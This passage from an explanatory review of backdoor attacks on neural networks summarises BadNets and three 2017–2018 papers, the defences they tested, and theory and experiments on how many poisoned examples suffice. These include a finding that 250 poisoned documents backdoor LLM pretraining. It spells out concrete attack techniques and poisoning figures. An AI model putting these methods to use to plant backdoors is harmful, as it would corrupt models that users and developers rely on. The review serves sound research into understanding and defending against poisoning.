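The last experiment tested the pre-trained-model attack. Acting as the attacker, Gu and colleagues trained a backdoored network on American signs. Then, acting as the user, they kept its convolutional layers, replaced its three fully connected layers and trained the new ones from scratch on clean photographs of Swedish signs, which had five classes instead of three. For comparison, they did the same with a network trained on American signs without a backdoor.

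Gu and colleagues found that the Swedish network built from a backdoored network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7% for the one built from a clean network. With the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the other network's was 70.2%. The neurons that had responded to the trigger on American signs also responded to it on Swedish ones. The backdoor had survived but was weaker, since the network still classified most triggered signs correctly. The attacker could also no longer choose the wrong label, because the user had replaced the layers that turn features into labels.

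The larger effect in the paper's abstract, an average drop in accuracy of 25% when the trigger is present, comes from a strengthened version of the attack. Before publishing the American network, the attacker finds the neurons that respond to the trigger and multiplies their input weights by a factor k to make them respond more strongly. The user then adapts the network as before.

| k | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger | Difference |
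|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 points |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 points |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 points |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 points |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 points |

Gu and colleagues highlight k = 20, which they say lowers accuracy on triggered images by 25% in exchange for a 3% drop on clean ones. The 25% figure matches a comparison with the honest Swedish network, which classified 70.2% of triggered signs correctly, 25.1 points more than the strengthened network. The 3% figure is too low under any obvious comparison, because the strengthened network's clean accuracy of 68.3% is 4.4 points below the honest network's and 6.6 points below the backdoored network's before strengthening.

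This drop in clean accuracy matters because of the acceptance test. A user who set a* at 70% would accept the honest network, the original backdoored one and the version with k = 10, but would reject the version that produced the headline figure. Raising k above 50 gains the attacker almost nothing, because clean accuracy then falls nearly as fast as triggered accuracy.

The fall in clean accuracy also qualifies the finding about dedicated neurons. If these neurons had output zero on clean Swedish signs, multiplying their output would not have changed clean accuracy. They must have responded to some features of clean signs too, at least Swedish ones.

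Gu and colleagues tested only one way of adapting a network, and it left the convolutional layers unchanged, including the neurons that detect the trigger. Retraining every layer would have made the backdoor less likely to survive, although Liu and colleagues later found that fine-tuning on clean American signs lowered the attack's success rate only from 99% to 92%.

### Getting someone to download the model

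The pre-trained-model attack depends on a user downloading the attacker's network, so Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pre-trained networks, with 39 models. A model's page could list a hash, a short code computed from the file, which users could check against their download to detect changes. They found 22 pages without one. The hash listed for a well-known model called Network in Network didn't match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this, so users apparently weren't checking.

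For the journal version, Gu and colleagues also examined Keras, a popular software library that downloads models automatically. Its download function was supposed to check each model's hash, but a bug prevented this. When they replaced the correct hash with zeros, Keras loaded the model anyway. They reported the bug to the library's developers.

A working hash check would stop someone from swapping a clean model for a backdoored one during the download, but not an attacker who uploads a backdoored model and lists its correct hash. Gu and colleagues also recommended digital signatures, which show who published a model, but users still have to decide whether to trust the publisher.

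### How much the attacker had to control

Most of the experiments used little of the power the threat model gives the attacker. Gu and colleagues mainly poisoned the training data, and set weights by hand only to strengthen the Swedish attack. But for some of the digit attacks, they also had to adjust the training settings before the training error would settle. That requires control over training, which someone who only slips bad examples into another person's dataset doesn't have. The poisoning rates would also be easier for a dishonest trainer to achieve than for an outsider, who would have to supply at least one in ten training images.

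The tasks were small, with ten digits in one and three kinds of sign in the other. The experiments don't show whether larger networks with thousands of possible answers would learn a backdoor as easily, or whether an attacker without control of the training could reliably backdoor an object detector. Dunnett and colleagues still assumed in 2026 that the attacker controlled the training, because earlier poisoning attacks on detectors kept failing in some cases even after they had greatly increased the share of poisoned images.

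## How did three other papers of 2017 and 2018 complete the model?

Three other groups were developing similar attacks at about the same time as Gu and colleagues. All four attacks have an injection phase and a triggering phase, but they differ in their triggers and in what the attacker needs. In *BadNets*, the attacker trains the network and the trigger is a pattern added to an ordinary input. A group at the University of Maryland used whole, unmodified inputs as triggers. A group at Berkeley showed that the attacker doesn't need to control the training or know anything about the model, and a group at Purdue University carried out its attack without the training data.

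### A stranger's face as the trigger

In *Neural Trojans* (October 2017), Liu and colleagues at Maryland gave the example of a company that buys a face-recognition network to control who enters a building. The vendor has trained the network to identify a spy as an employee. The spy's face is the trigger, so the spy doesn't need a sticker.

Liu and colleagues distinguished legitimate inputs, which are the kind of data the buyer expects and can test with, from illegitimate ones, which the attacker draws from elsewhere. A trigger that resembled the legitimate data too closely would turn up in tests and lower the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs. For example, a buyer who tests the network only on photographs of employees will not see how it responds to a spy's face.

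This changes the second term of the formula for the attacker's two aims. It no longer averages the loss over ordinary inputs with a trigger added, T(x), but over inputs z of the attacker's own kind:

average of L(f(z), target) over the attacker's inputs z

The experiment used handwritten digits as legitimate inputs and the digit 4 printed in many computer fonts as triggers. Liu and colleagues trained ten small networks, each with a different target label, on 60,000 handwritten digits and 864 printed 4s, a poisoning rate of 1.4%. On average, the networks gave the target label to 99.2% of new printed 4s. They classified 97.77% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 97.97% for a network without a backdoor.

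A buyer who happened to try some printed digits would have noticed that the model misclassified the 4s, but would be much less likely to come across one particular stranger's face by chance.

### The first defences and what they cost

Liu and colleagues also tested three defences for the buyer.

| Defence | Printed 4s | Handwritten digits | What the buyer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject unusual inputs | 99.8% rejected | 12.2% also rejected | labelled data |
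| Retrain the network on clean data | 5.9% still get the target label | accuracy falls by about 2 points | labelled data and weights that can be changed |
| Reconstruct each input first | 9.8% still get the target label | accuracy falls by 2.4 points | unlabelled data |

The buyer can't train a detector on examples of the trigger without knowing what it is. Liu and colleagues instead trained ten classifiers on legitimate images, each to recognise one digit, and rejected any image that none of the ten accepted. The table gives the figures for decision trees. Support vector machines did worse, catching 72.6% of triggers and rejecting 13.4% of ordinary digits.

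Rejecting 12.2% of ordinary inputs is a serious drawback if triggers are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is a trigger. Out of 100,000 inputs, the detector would catch nearly all of the 100 triggers, but it would also reject about 12,200 ordinary inputs, or about 122 for every trigger.

To test retraining, Liu and colleagues continued training the backdoored networks on up to 12,000 clean images, a fifth of the original number. This lowered accuracy by about 2 points. The network without a backdoor lost about as much, so a customer of an honest vendor would also lose accuracy by taking this precaution.

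The last defence puts an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it, in front of the purchased network. An autoencoder trained only on handwritten digits reconstructs those well but distorts printed ones, often so much that they no longer trigger the backdoor. The buyer doesn't need access to the purchased network's weights, which a vendor may have locked or built into a chip.

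The 9.8% that remains is about what a network with no backdoor would score. Each of the ten networks has a different target label, so whatever label a clean network gives to a printed 4, it matches exactly one of the ten targets, for a score of 10%. With the autoencoder in place, the backdoored networks also gave the same answer as the clean one for 96.8% of the printed 4s, which suggests that the backdoors did not cause the remaining 9.8%. The 5.9% after retraining is also no higher than a clean network would score, though the average could hide a single network in which the backdoor survived.

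In their experiments, Liu and colleagues trained the detectors on 60,000 labelled images, as many as they had used for the network itself. A buyer with that much labelled data might not need a vendor to train the network, so these defences may be practical for few buyers.

### An insider who can only add photographs

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (December 2017), by Xinyun Chen and colleagues at Berkeley, describes an attacker who, unlike the Maryland vendor, does not run the training. This attacker knows neither the model nor the training data, and can only add a small number of labelled examples. The paper's example is an insider at a company that uses face recognition instead of badges. Someone who helps collect the photographs could add a few under the chief executive's name, and later enter rooms reserved for the chief executive.

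Chen and colleagues define such an attack by a target label, a backdoor key k and a rule Σ (sigma). The key corresponds to the trigger. The rule turns it into a set of inputs, Σ(k), all of which should receive the target label:

Pr[ f(x) = target ] should be high, for example above 90%, for inputs x in Σ(k)

The definition uses a set because a camera never takes exactly the same picture twice.

There are two kinds of key. In an input-instance-key attack, the key is one complete image, such as a photograph of the attacker, and Σ(k) contains slight variations of that image, so the key works for only one person. In a pattern-key attack, the key is a pattern, such as a pair of glasses, and Σ(k) contains any face with that pattern on it, so anyone who knows which glasses to wear can use the key.

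Chen and colleagues tested both kinds on a collection of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, taken from online videos. For the instance key, they took a photograph of one person, made five copies with slight random noise and labelled them as someone else. In all ten repetitions of the experiment, the trained network gave that false label to the original photograph and to all 20 new noisy copies. Its clean accuracy was between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning.

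Five poisoned images in 600,000 is very few, but the task was easy because the test images were almost identical to the poisoned ones. The noise changed each pixel by at most 5 on a scale from 0 to 255. The result doesn't show that the network would accept a new photograph of the same person from another angle. An instance-key attack is also close to targeted poisoning, because the attacker adds nothing to the input when the model is in use.

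### Faint in training, strong at the door

Pattern keys require more poisoned images because the network has to recognise the pattern on many different faces. Chen and colleagues first blended a pattern k into a whole photograph x:

blended image = α × k + (1 − α) × x

The blend ratio α (alpha) sets the strength of the pattern. At 0 the photograph is unchanged, and at 1 only the pattern is left.

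The attacker can use a different α in each phase. The pattern should be faint in the training data, which people may look through, but it can be stronger when the attacker stands in front of a camera, where there may be nobody watching. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues added 115 training photographs containing a random noise pattern at α = 0.2, which is hard to see. The attack then succeeded on 1.8% of images with the pattern at α = 0.1, 53.7% at α = 0.2 and 97.4% at α = 0.5. In *BadNets*, the trigger had looked much the same in both phases.

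An attacker can't blend noise into a live camera image, so Chen and colleagues used glasses as the trigger instead. They pasted purple sunglasses onto 57 faces and gave all of them the target label. The model then assigned that label to about 90% of faces with the sunglasses. With medium-sized or large sunglasses, the rate was above 90% even when the sunglasses were faint in the training images and at full strength only in the test images.

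The number of poisoned images needed depended on the pattern. With faint black-framed reading glasses in a large size, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate of 7.25%, and matching the sunglasses took about ten times as many. Chen and colleagues suggest that sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face. With 577 poisoned images, every pair of glasses they tried worked more than 90% of the time. The wrong pair never triggered the backdoor.

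Fifty-seven images are about 0.01% of the collection, roughly a thousandth of the lowest poisoning rate in *BadNets*, but they all carry one person's name. The collection has about 470 images per person on average, so 57 more would make up about 11% of the photographs under the target's name, and they would show other people. Someone who checked the chief executive's pictures could notice that one in nine was of somebody else, even if the glasses were too faint to see. Li and colleagues, who credit Chen and colleagues with the first discussion of invisible triggers, also make the general point that hiding the trigger doesn't hide the wrong label.

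The attacker in these experiments also had an advantage that a real one might lack. Chen and colleagues gave the attacker and the victim different images from the same collection, so the poisoned images matched the victim's data in style and cropping.

### Real glasses

To test physical triggers, Chen and colleagues photographed five friends wearing real sunglasses and reading glasses, from five angles each. They used one person's photographs for testing and poisoned the training data with the other four people's photographs and up to 180 images with digitally added glasses. The training data contained no images of the tested person.

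After the attacker had added 40 poisoned images, the sunglasses worked in every photograph for two of the five people, but for the other three they still failed in some photographs after 200. The reading glasses were less reliable, although with 80 poisoned images they worked for everyone in at least one photograph out of five. One success in five could be enough for an intruder who can turn their head and try again. These figures are rough, because with five photographs per person, each photograph changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

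The attack also required real photographs of people wearing the glasses, because digitally edited ones were not enough. Gu and colleagues had trained only on digitally added Post-it notes and then triggered the backdoor with a real one on a stop sign, but their attacker controlled the training and could poison far more of the data.

### Three defences that failed against the insider

Chen and colleagues tried to stop their own attacks. Counting the images for each person didn't help, because the numbers varied widely even before poisoning. They also calculated the average of all training images and removed the 5% that differed most from it. This would discard about 30,000 of 600,000 images, but it caught no poisoned ones, whether the attack used an instance key or faint glasses.

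For the third defence, they took a network that other researchers had trained on clean faces and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned data. This made some attacks harder. Faint purple sunglasses now needed 1,154 poisoned images to succeed 95.1% of the time. But the random noise pattern worked 99.9% of the time with only 11 images, and five were still enough for an instance key. Clean early layers can make an attack easier if they respond strongly to the chosen pattern.

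### A backdoor without any training data

Liu, Ma and colleagues presented the third paper, *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, at the security conference NDSS in February 2018. Companies and researchers often publish a trained network but keep the data private. The paper considers an attacker who downloads such a network, adds a backdoor and publishes the altered version. The attacker can read and change every weight but has none of the original training or test data.

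The obvious method is to continue training the network on other images with the trigger added. Liu and colleagues tried this on VGG-Face, a public network that recognises 2,622 people. They used a technique that makes only small changes to the weights, so that the network keeps its existing abilities. The trigger worked on 99% of the added photographs but on only 36% of the people the network was already trained to recognise. The changes were too small to override what it had learned about those faces.

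Their successful attack has three stages, all of them part of the injection phase.

The first stage produces the trigger. The attacker chooses its shape and position, for example a small logo in one corner, and selects a neuron in one of the middle layers. A good choice is a neuron with strong connections to the layer before it, because changes in the input can then affect it easily. The attacker gradually adjusts the colours inside the shape to minimise

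(desired value of the neuron − actual value of the neuron)²

In one example, this raised a neuron's output from 0 to 107. The resulting trigger is a multicoloured patch that makes the neuron respond far more strongly than usual.

The second stage produces substitute training data. For each person the network was trained to recognize, the attacker starts with an average face, made from unrelated public photographs, and adjusts its pixels until the network confidently identifies it as that person. The resulting image usually looks nothing like the person, but it serves the same purpose in training as a real photograph of them. The attacker also smooths these images so that the network doesn't learn to rely on stray specks.

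In the third stage, the attacker retrains only the layers after the selected neuron. Each substitute image appears twice, once unchanged with its own label and once with the trigger and the target label. The retraining strengthens the path from the selected neuron to the target label and weakens other connections to that label, so that the network doesn't assign it to ordinary faces by mistake.

### Why not use any trigger?

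An attacker would rather choose the trigger freely, as in *BadNets*, and Liu and colleagues also tried this. They assumed the attacker had obtained some training images. They added an ordinary logo to these images, found the neurons that responded to it and increased the weights from those neurons to the output. The network's accuracy on clean images fell from 78% to 65%, and the attack succeeded 64% of the time.

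Their explanation is that an arbitrary logo affects many neurons slightly and none strongly. To turn these small effects into a confident wrong answer, the attacker has to change many weights, which the network also uses to recognize ordinary faces. A calculated trigger strongly affects one neuron, so the attacker can leave most of the network unchanged.

The choice of neuron also matters. In one comparison, a randomly selected neuron didn't respond to the trigger at all, and the attack's success rate on familiar faces was 47.4%, compared with 91.6% for a well-connected neuron. Fitting the trigger directly to the target label's output neuron gave a success rate of only 18.7%, partly because there were no later layers to retrain.

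Arbitrary triggers can work well when the network learns them during training on real data, as in the attacks by Gu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. An attacker who has only a finished model has somewhat less freedom in choosing the trigger.

### Results on five networks

Liu and colleagues attacked five networks. The table covers the four that are classifiers, each tested on the data that came with it and on similar data from elsewhere.

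| Task | Trigger | Clean accuracy before and after | Success, original data | Success, other data | Time on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces | coloured patch | 78.0%, 75.4% | 95.5% | 100% | 3.6 days |
| Recognising speech | short noise | 99%, 96% | 100% | 100% | 7 hours |
| Estimating age | coloured patch | 55.8%, 55.6% | 100% | 100% | 7 hours |
| Judging a sentence's attitude | five words | 79.0%, 75.5% | 90.8% | 88.6% | 1.7 hours |

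For the four classifiers, the paper reports averages of 2.35% extra error on clean data and 96.58% success on the original data with the trigger added. The fifth network outputs steering angles for a simulated car, so it has no such success rate. Liu and colleagues measured its error as the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and correct angles. The error on ordinary roads was 0.018, the same as before the attack. When a certain billboard was in view, the error was 0.393 and the car turned right and drove off the road.

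The success rate for sentences overstates the trigger's effect, because the target label was "positive" and the rate includes sentences that were already positive. If these made up half of the data and all kept their label, the trigger worked on about 82% of the negative sentences.

The trigger worked better on strangers' faces than on faces the network had been trained to recognize. The network doesn't strongly favor any identity for a stranger's face, so the trigger has less to override. An intruder would usually be a stranger, so the 100% figure is the relevant one for a door lock. The trigger also had to be fairly visible. With a square patch, the success rate on familiar faces fell from 98.8% when the patch was opaque to 36.2% when it was 70% transparent.

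Liu and colleagues write that the attack takes less than a day even for a very complex network, but their measurements for the face network add up to about 87 hours. In their conference slides, they give the time as several days on a laptop without a graphics processor. Nearly all of that time went into making substitute images for 2,622 people. Several days on a laptop is still little computation compared with training such a network from scratch.

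### A backdoored model that scores better than the original

In *BadNets*, the altered network has to pass the user's accuracy test. Liu and colleagues showed that an altered network can score higher than the original. They retrained the age network on data that included the public data users would test with, and its accuracy on that data rose by 7.9 points. Of two well-known image classifiers retrained the same way, one gained 2.7 points and responded to the trigger 99% of the time, while the other gained 0.3 points and responded 66.4% of the time.

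These networks score higher only because their training included the test data. But a user who compares published models by their scores on a public dataset might choose the backdoored one. A private test set would remove this advantage.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the backdoor survives when a user adapts the model. They retrained the last two layers of the age network to recognise gender instead. The new network correctly classified 76.2% of ordinary faces and 56.0% of faces with the trigger, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A network adapted from a clean original scored 76.7% and 74.8%.

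They suggested looking at a network's mistakes as a possible defence. The clean face network's errors were spread almost evenly over all 2,622 people, while the backdoored network's were concentrated on the target. They don't say whether these errors included images with the trigger. If the pattern appears even without such images, a user could check for it before using the network. Otherwise, the check would only work once an attack had begun.

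### The four attacks side by side

*ConFoc* (2020), a paper on defences, describes *BadNets* as having two phases, in which the attacker first generates the model and then exploits it. The other three attacks also fit this description, except that in the Berkeley attack the victim unknowingly generates the model. The table compares what each attack requires.

| Paper | Attacker's access | Trigger | Victim | Cost of the attack |
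|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | the training process and data | any pattern, added to an input | someone who outsources training or downloads a model | training a network, with at least 10% poisoned data for digits |
| *Neural Trojans* | the training process and data | whole inputs of an unexpected kind | a company that buys a finished network | training a network, with 1.4% poisoned data |
| *Targeted Backdoor Attacks* | a few labelled training examples | one image, or a pattern such as glasses | an organisation that trains its own network | 5 poisoned images for an instance key, 57 or more for most patterns |
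| *Trojaning Attack* | the finished network | a calculated pattern in a chosen shape | someone who downloads the altered network | 1.7 hours to 3.6 days on a laptop |

The resources these attacks need can't be compared directly, because the tasks differ so much in size. The differences in the access they require are more informative. An organisation that trains its own network is safe from a dishonest trainer but not from the insider in the Berkeley attack. Keeping the training data secret doesn't protect a published model from the Purdue attack.

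### Which paper came first?

Later accounts usually name *BadNets* as the first backdoor attack. NIST calls it the first backdoor poisoning attack and describes the work of Chen and colleagues as concurrent. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, calls *BadNets* the first work on backdoors in image classifiers. It places the Purdue attack shortly afterwards and omits the Maryland and Berkeley papers from its list of foundational works. *A Survey on Neural Trojans*, from the University of Maryland, instead credits "Liu et al." with the discovery in 2017. The survey describes an attack that mixes a few malicious examples into the training data, which fits the earlier paper from the same university.

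The dates mostly support *BadNets*, which appeared in August 2017, two months before the Maryland paper and four before the Berkeley one. The Purdue paper is harder to date. Liu and colleagues issued it as a university technical report before the conference, and the library record gives only the year 2017. Chen and colleagues cite it, so it was out by December, but it could have come before or after *BadNets*. NIST's claim holds either way, since the Purdue attacker retrains a finished model rather than poisoning the victim's training data. The broader claim by Reese and colleagues would be wrong if the technical report came first.

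The groups seem to have arrived at the idea separately. Chen and colleagues describe the other three papers as concurrent and independent. *Neural Trojans* cites neither *BadNets* nor the Purdue report, and the conference version of the Purdue paper doesn't cite *BadNets* or *Neural Trojans*.

That paper does cite Geigel's attack of 2013. Liu and colleagues distinguish it from their own attack because it interferes with the original training and makes the network output encoded commands. Geigel was first by four years if any secret function hidden in a network's weights counts as a backdoor, but if the trigger has to change the network's own prediction, *BadNets* is the earliest of these papers with a known month of publication.

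## Why does a network learn the backdoor, and how much poisoned data does it take?

The poisoning rates in the attacks described so far range from 50% in some *BadNets* experiments to less than 0.001% for Chen and colleagues, who needed 5 poisoned images for one kind of trigger and about 50 for another. Because this range is so wide, the share of poisoned data may be the wrong thing to measure. A small worked example shows how a fixed number of poisoned examples could be enough, regardless of how much clean data there is.

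### A toy model

The example is only an illustration and doesn't describe any real network. It uses a logistic classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results to get a score s, and turns the score into a probability:

probability of the target label = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a probability of one half, and a score of −4 gives about 2%.

Suppose the classifier has one extra input for the trigger, which is 1 when the sticker is on the sign and 0 otherwise. In clean data it is always 0. Its weight w starts at 0, and the other weights are already trained and stay fixed. For a stop sign, they give the target label "speed limit" a score of −4, so with the sticker the score is −4 + w.

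Training takes one example at a time and changes w by

0.2 × (label − predicted probability) × trigger input

where 0.2 is the step size, and the label is 1 for "speed limit" and 0 for anything else. For a clean example the trigger input is 0, so w doesn't change. For a poisoned example the trigger input and the label are both 1, so w rises by 0.2 × (1 − predicted probability). The first few poisoned examples raise w by almost 0.2 each, because the prediction is almost entirely wrong. The steps shrink as the prediction gets closer to the attacker's label. After about 25 poisoned examples the target label has a probability of one half, and after about 130 it has a probability of 95%.

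The number of poisoned examples needed to reach a score s is roughly

(s + e^s + 3.98) / 0.2

The amount of clean data doesn't appear in this formula, so 130 poisoned examples would create an equally strong backdoor in a training set of 10,000 (a poisoning rate of 1.3%) or one million (0.013%).

Real networks differ from the toy model in several ways. The trigger isn't a separate input, so the network has to learn to detect it from pixels or words, using weights that also serve the ordinary task. Clean examples change those weights too, and can weaken the backdoor. The starting score can also vary, because more clean training may make the network more confident in the correct answer. If the score for a stop sign fell from −4 to −6, it would take about 35 poisoned examples instead of 25 to reach one half, a small increase given that the clean data might have grown many times over. Training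 also often goes through the same data repeatedly, in which case 13 poisoned examples seen ten times would have the same effect as 130.

### Room for a second rule

An attacker can plant a backdoor only in a model with spare capacity. For problems with two classes, Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, define the memorization capacity of a type of model as the number of separate groups of inputs, none of which occur in ordinary data, that it can label in any way while still labelling every ordinary input correctly. A backdoor attack exists if the capacity for triggered inputs is at least one, and if it is zero, no attack can meet their definition of success.

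One of their examples uses points on a line. Suppose the correct rule is "yes" on the left half and "no" on the right half, so the answer switches once. A model that can switch up to five times has four switches to spare. Giving a single point a different answer from its neighbours takes two switches, so the model can give any answers at two isolated points and still follow the correct rule everywhere else.

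Images offer far more capacity for backdoors. If a linear classifier has 1,000 inputs but the ordinary data varies in only 600 independent directions, the memorization capacity is at least 400. In images of handwritten digits, the corner pixels that are always dark are examples of unused directions. With enough unused directions, a random pattern is very likely to work as a trigger, even if the attacker knows nothing about the data. Some problems, however, have zero capacity. For example, if the classifier's boundary is a flat surface through a fixed point and ordinary data occurs everywhere around that point, any change to the classifier causes errors on ordinary inputs.

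Manoj and Blum also worked out how many poisoned examples are enough. The number is proportional to

(VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the accepted risk that the whole attack fails. The VC dimension measures how flexible the type of model is, as the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. As in the toy model, the amount of clean data doesn't matter, so the poisoning rate can be as low as the attacker likes. But the VC dimension generally grows with the size of the network, so the theorem doesn't imply that large and small networks need the same number of poisoned examples. It also assumes that training finds a rule with no errors on the training data, including the poisoned part.

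A network with enough capacity to learn a backdoor doesn't necessarily learn it. Developers often add regularisation, a penalty on large weights that favours simpler rules. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) studied its effect by gradually increasing how much the poisoned examples counted in training, from nothing to as much as clean ones, and recording how fast the loss on triggered inputs fell. Most of their tasks, such as telling 7s from 1s, had two classes and 1,500 training images, and most of their models were simple classifiers. The models learned the backdoor faster when they were more complex, when the attacker poisoned more of the data, and when the trigger was larger or easier to see.

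Cinà and colleagues also found settings at which the classifier was accurate on clean images but the backdoor failed. They argue that a backdoor requires a much more complicated rule than the ordinary task does, and that strong regularisation prevents the classifier from learning such a rule. This difference in complexity may be smaller or absent for a large network whose ordinary task already needs a very complicated rule.

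Regularisation also makes the poisoning rate matter again. Suppose every training step in the toy model, clean or poisoned, shrinks w by 0.2 × 0.001 × w. To hold the target's probability at one half, w has to stay at 4. At that value, a poisoned step adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and every step, clean or poisoned, subtracts 0.0008. The gains and losses balance only if 0.8% of the steps are poisoned. At a lower rate, w settles below 4, however long training lasts and however many poisoned examples it includes in total.

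### A trigger is one more feature

A network can quickly learn the distinguishing features of an unusual dog breed from a few photographs. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a trigger is a feature like any other, and that nobody can distinguish triggers from other features without making assumptions about the data or the attack.

In one experiment, the researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto cats in ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, and left the labels as they were. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the network more likely to answer "cat". A collection in which many cats happened to wear hats could have the same effect without an attacker. In another experiment, they left the training data unchanged and found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball".

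Reese and colleagues found many such "natural trojans" in models that nobody had attacked. Their example is a network that has learned to associate cows with grass. An attacker could exploit this shortcut much as they would a planted trigger. The two differ in who chose the feature and why, which the training data doesn't show.

To compare features, Khaddaj and colleagues define the strength of a feature as the effect of adding one more example of it:

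strength at k = average output with k + 1 examples − average output with k examples

Here the output is the model's margin, meaning how strongly it favours a given label over the alternatives. The researchers put a small red square on 1% of the images in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and gave those images the target label. They then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the images, so the number of poisoned images varied between models. Models trained on more poisoned images favoured the target label more strongly for images with the square, while their output on clean images stayed the same.

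The effect of adding poisoned images eventually levels off. With 5% of the images poisoned, each half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and a few more or fewer made no difference. When the network was trained on only 30% of the data, with about 750 poisoned images, extra ones had a clear effect again. The toy model behaves similarly, since each poisoned example changes w very little once the prediction is nearly certain.

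A network should also learn a strong feature early. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* with nine attacks, each poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10. In every case the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and for six of the attacks the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. It generally fell faster for stronger attacks. The ordinary task takes longer to learn because some clean images are hard to classify, while the poisoned images all share one simple pattern that predicts the label.

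A network that learns a backdoor quickly may still need many poisoned examples, because two passes over the training data at a 10% poisoning rate show it 5,000 poisoned images twice. But when Li and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.5%, or 250 images, four of six attacks still had success rates near 100%. They report that some powerful attacks can succeed with 50 or 100 images. Two of the nine attacks slowed the learning of the poisoned images somewhat, so an attacker may be able to make the backdoor less conspicuous during training. Li and colleagues think this has a limit, because a trigger that is hard to learn needs more poisoned data.

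### How ordinary variation resists the trigger

In the toy model, the trigger input is always 0 in clean data, so clean data has no effect on the trigger's weight. But a real trigger usually overlaps with ordinary variation. If it is a bright patch in a corner, some clean images will be bright there too, and training on them makes the network rely less on that brightness.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, analysed this for logistic regression and related methods. They proved, for one standard loss function, that a trigger of a given strength works best in the direction where clean data varies least. The toy model is the extreme case, where clean data does not vary in the trigger's direction. They saw the same pattern in experiments with ResNet-18, a common image network, trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned.

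Their other main result concerns how strong the trigger should be in the training data if its strength at the time of use is fixed. For the same loss function, the weight that the classifier gives to the trigger is approximately

A × α / (B + C × α²)

where α is the trigger's strength in training, and A, B and C are positive numbers that don't depend on it. This rises at first and then falls. A very faint trigger leaves little trace. A very strong one makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that a small weight is enough, and with a small weight a weaker trigger has little effect later. An attacker therefore gains nothing from making training triggers as strong as possible. This fits the tactic of Chen and colleagues, who used faint patterns in training and strong ones in front of the camera.

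These results are mainly about models that can't learn new features. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, compared such a model with one that can. They asked how much stronger the trigger has to become as the poisoning rate π gets smaller:

without feature learning: required strength is proportional to 1 / √π

with feature learning: required strength is proportional to 1 / √√π

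If the attacker has one hundredth as much poisoned data, the trigger has to be ten times as strong in a model without feature learning, but only about three times as strong in a model with it.

In the simpler model, training gives the trigger a weight proportional to πα. A triggered input multiplies this weight by α, so the total effect is proportional to πα². The other model contains a neuron that responds to the square of the trigger's strength. Training gives this neuron a weight roughly proportional to πα², and a triggered input multiplies it by α², so the total effect is roughly proportional to πα⁴. When α is large, this second effect is much greater. In experiments on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, networks that learn features also needed a weaker trigger.

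In this theory the poisoning rate still matters, though less than in a linear model. If the clean data grew twentyfold and the number of poisoned examples stayed the same, the trigger would have to be about twice as strong with feature learning and about four and a half times as strong without it. So the theory explains only part of the experimental result that prompted it, in which the same trigger and number of poisoned documents worked even when the amount of clean data varied more than twentyfold.

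### 250 documents

That result comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, they studied pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. For the largest model Souly and colleagues trained, 0.1% would have been 260 million tokens (words or parts of words).

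The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the most efficient amount for a given computing budget, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

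Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then a few hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining, while many other behaviours only become visible once the model has learned to follow instructions. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had clearly broken down.

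The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by over 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training across models, after they had seen about the same number of poisoned documents.

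Larger models in this experiment also had more clean data. Souly and colleagues accept that two effects may have cancelled out, since more clean text might weaken the backdoor while a larger model might learn it from fewer examples. The runs with half and twice the usual text separate these effects, but only over a fourfold range of data and only for the smaller models. The distinction matters little to an attacker, because developers usually increase model size and data together. It matters more for predicting what happens if they train a model of the same size on far more text.

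### Other behaviours and other stages of training

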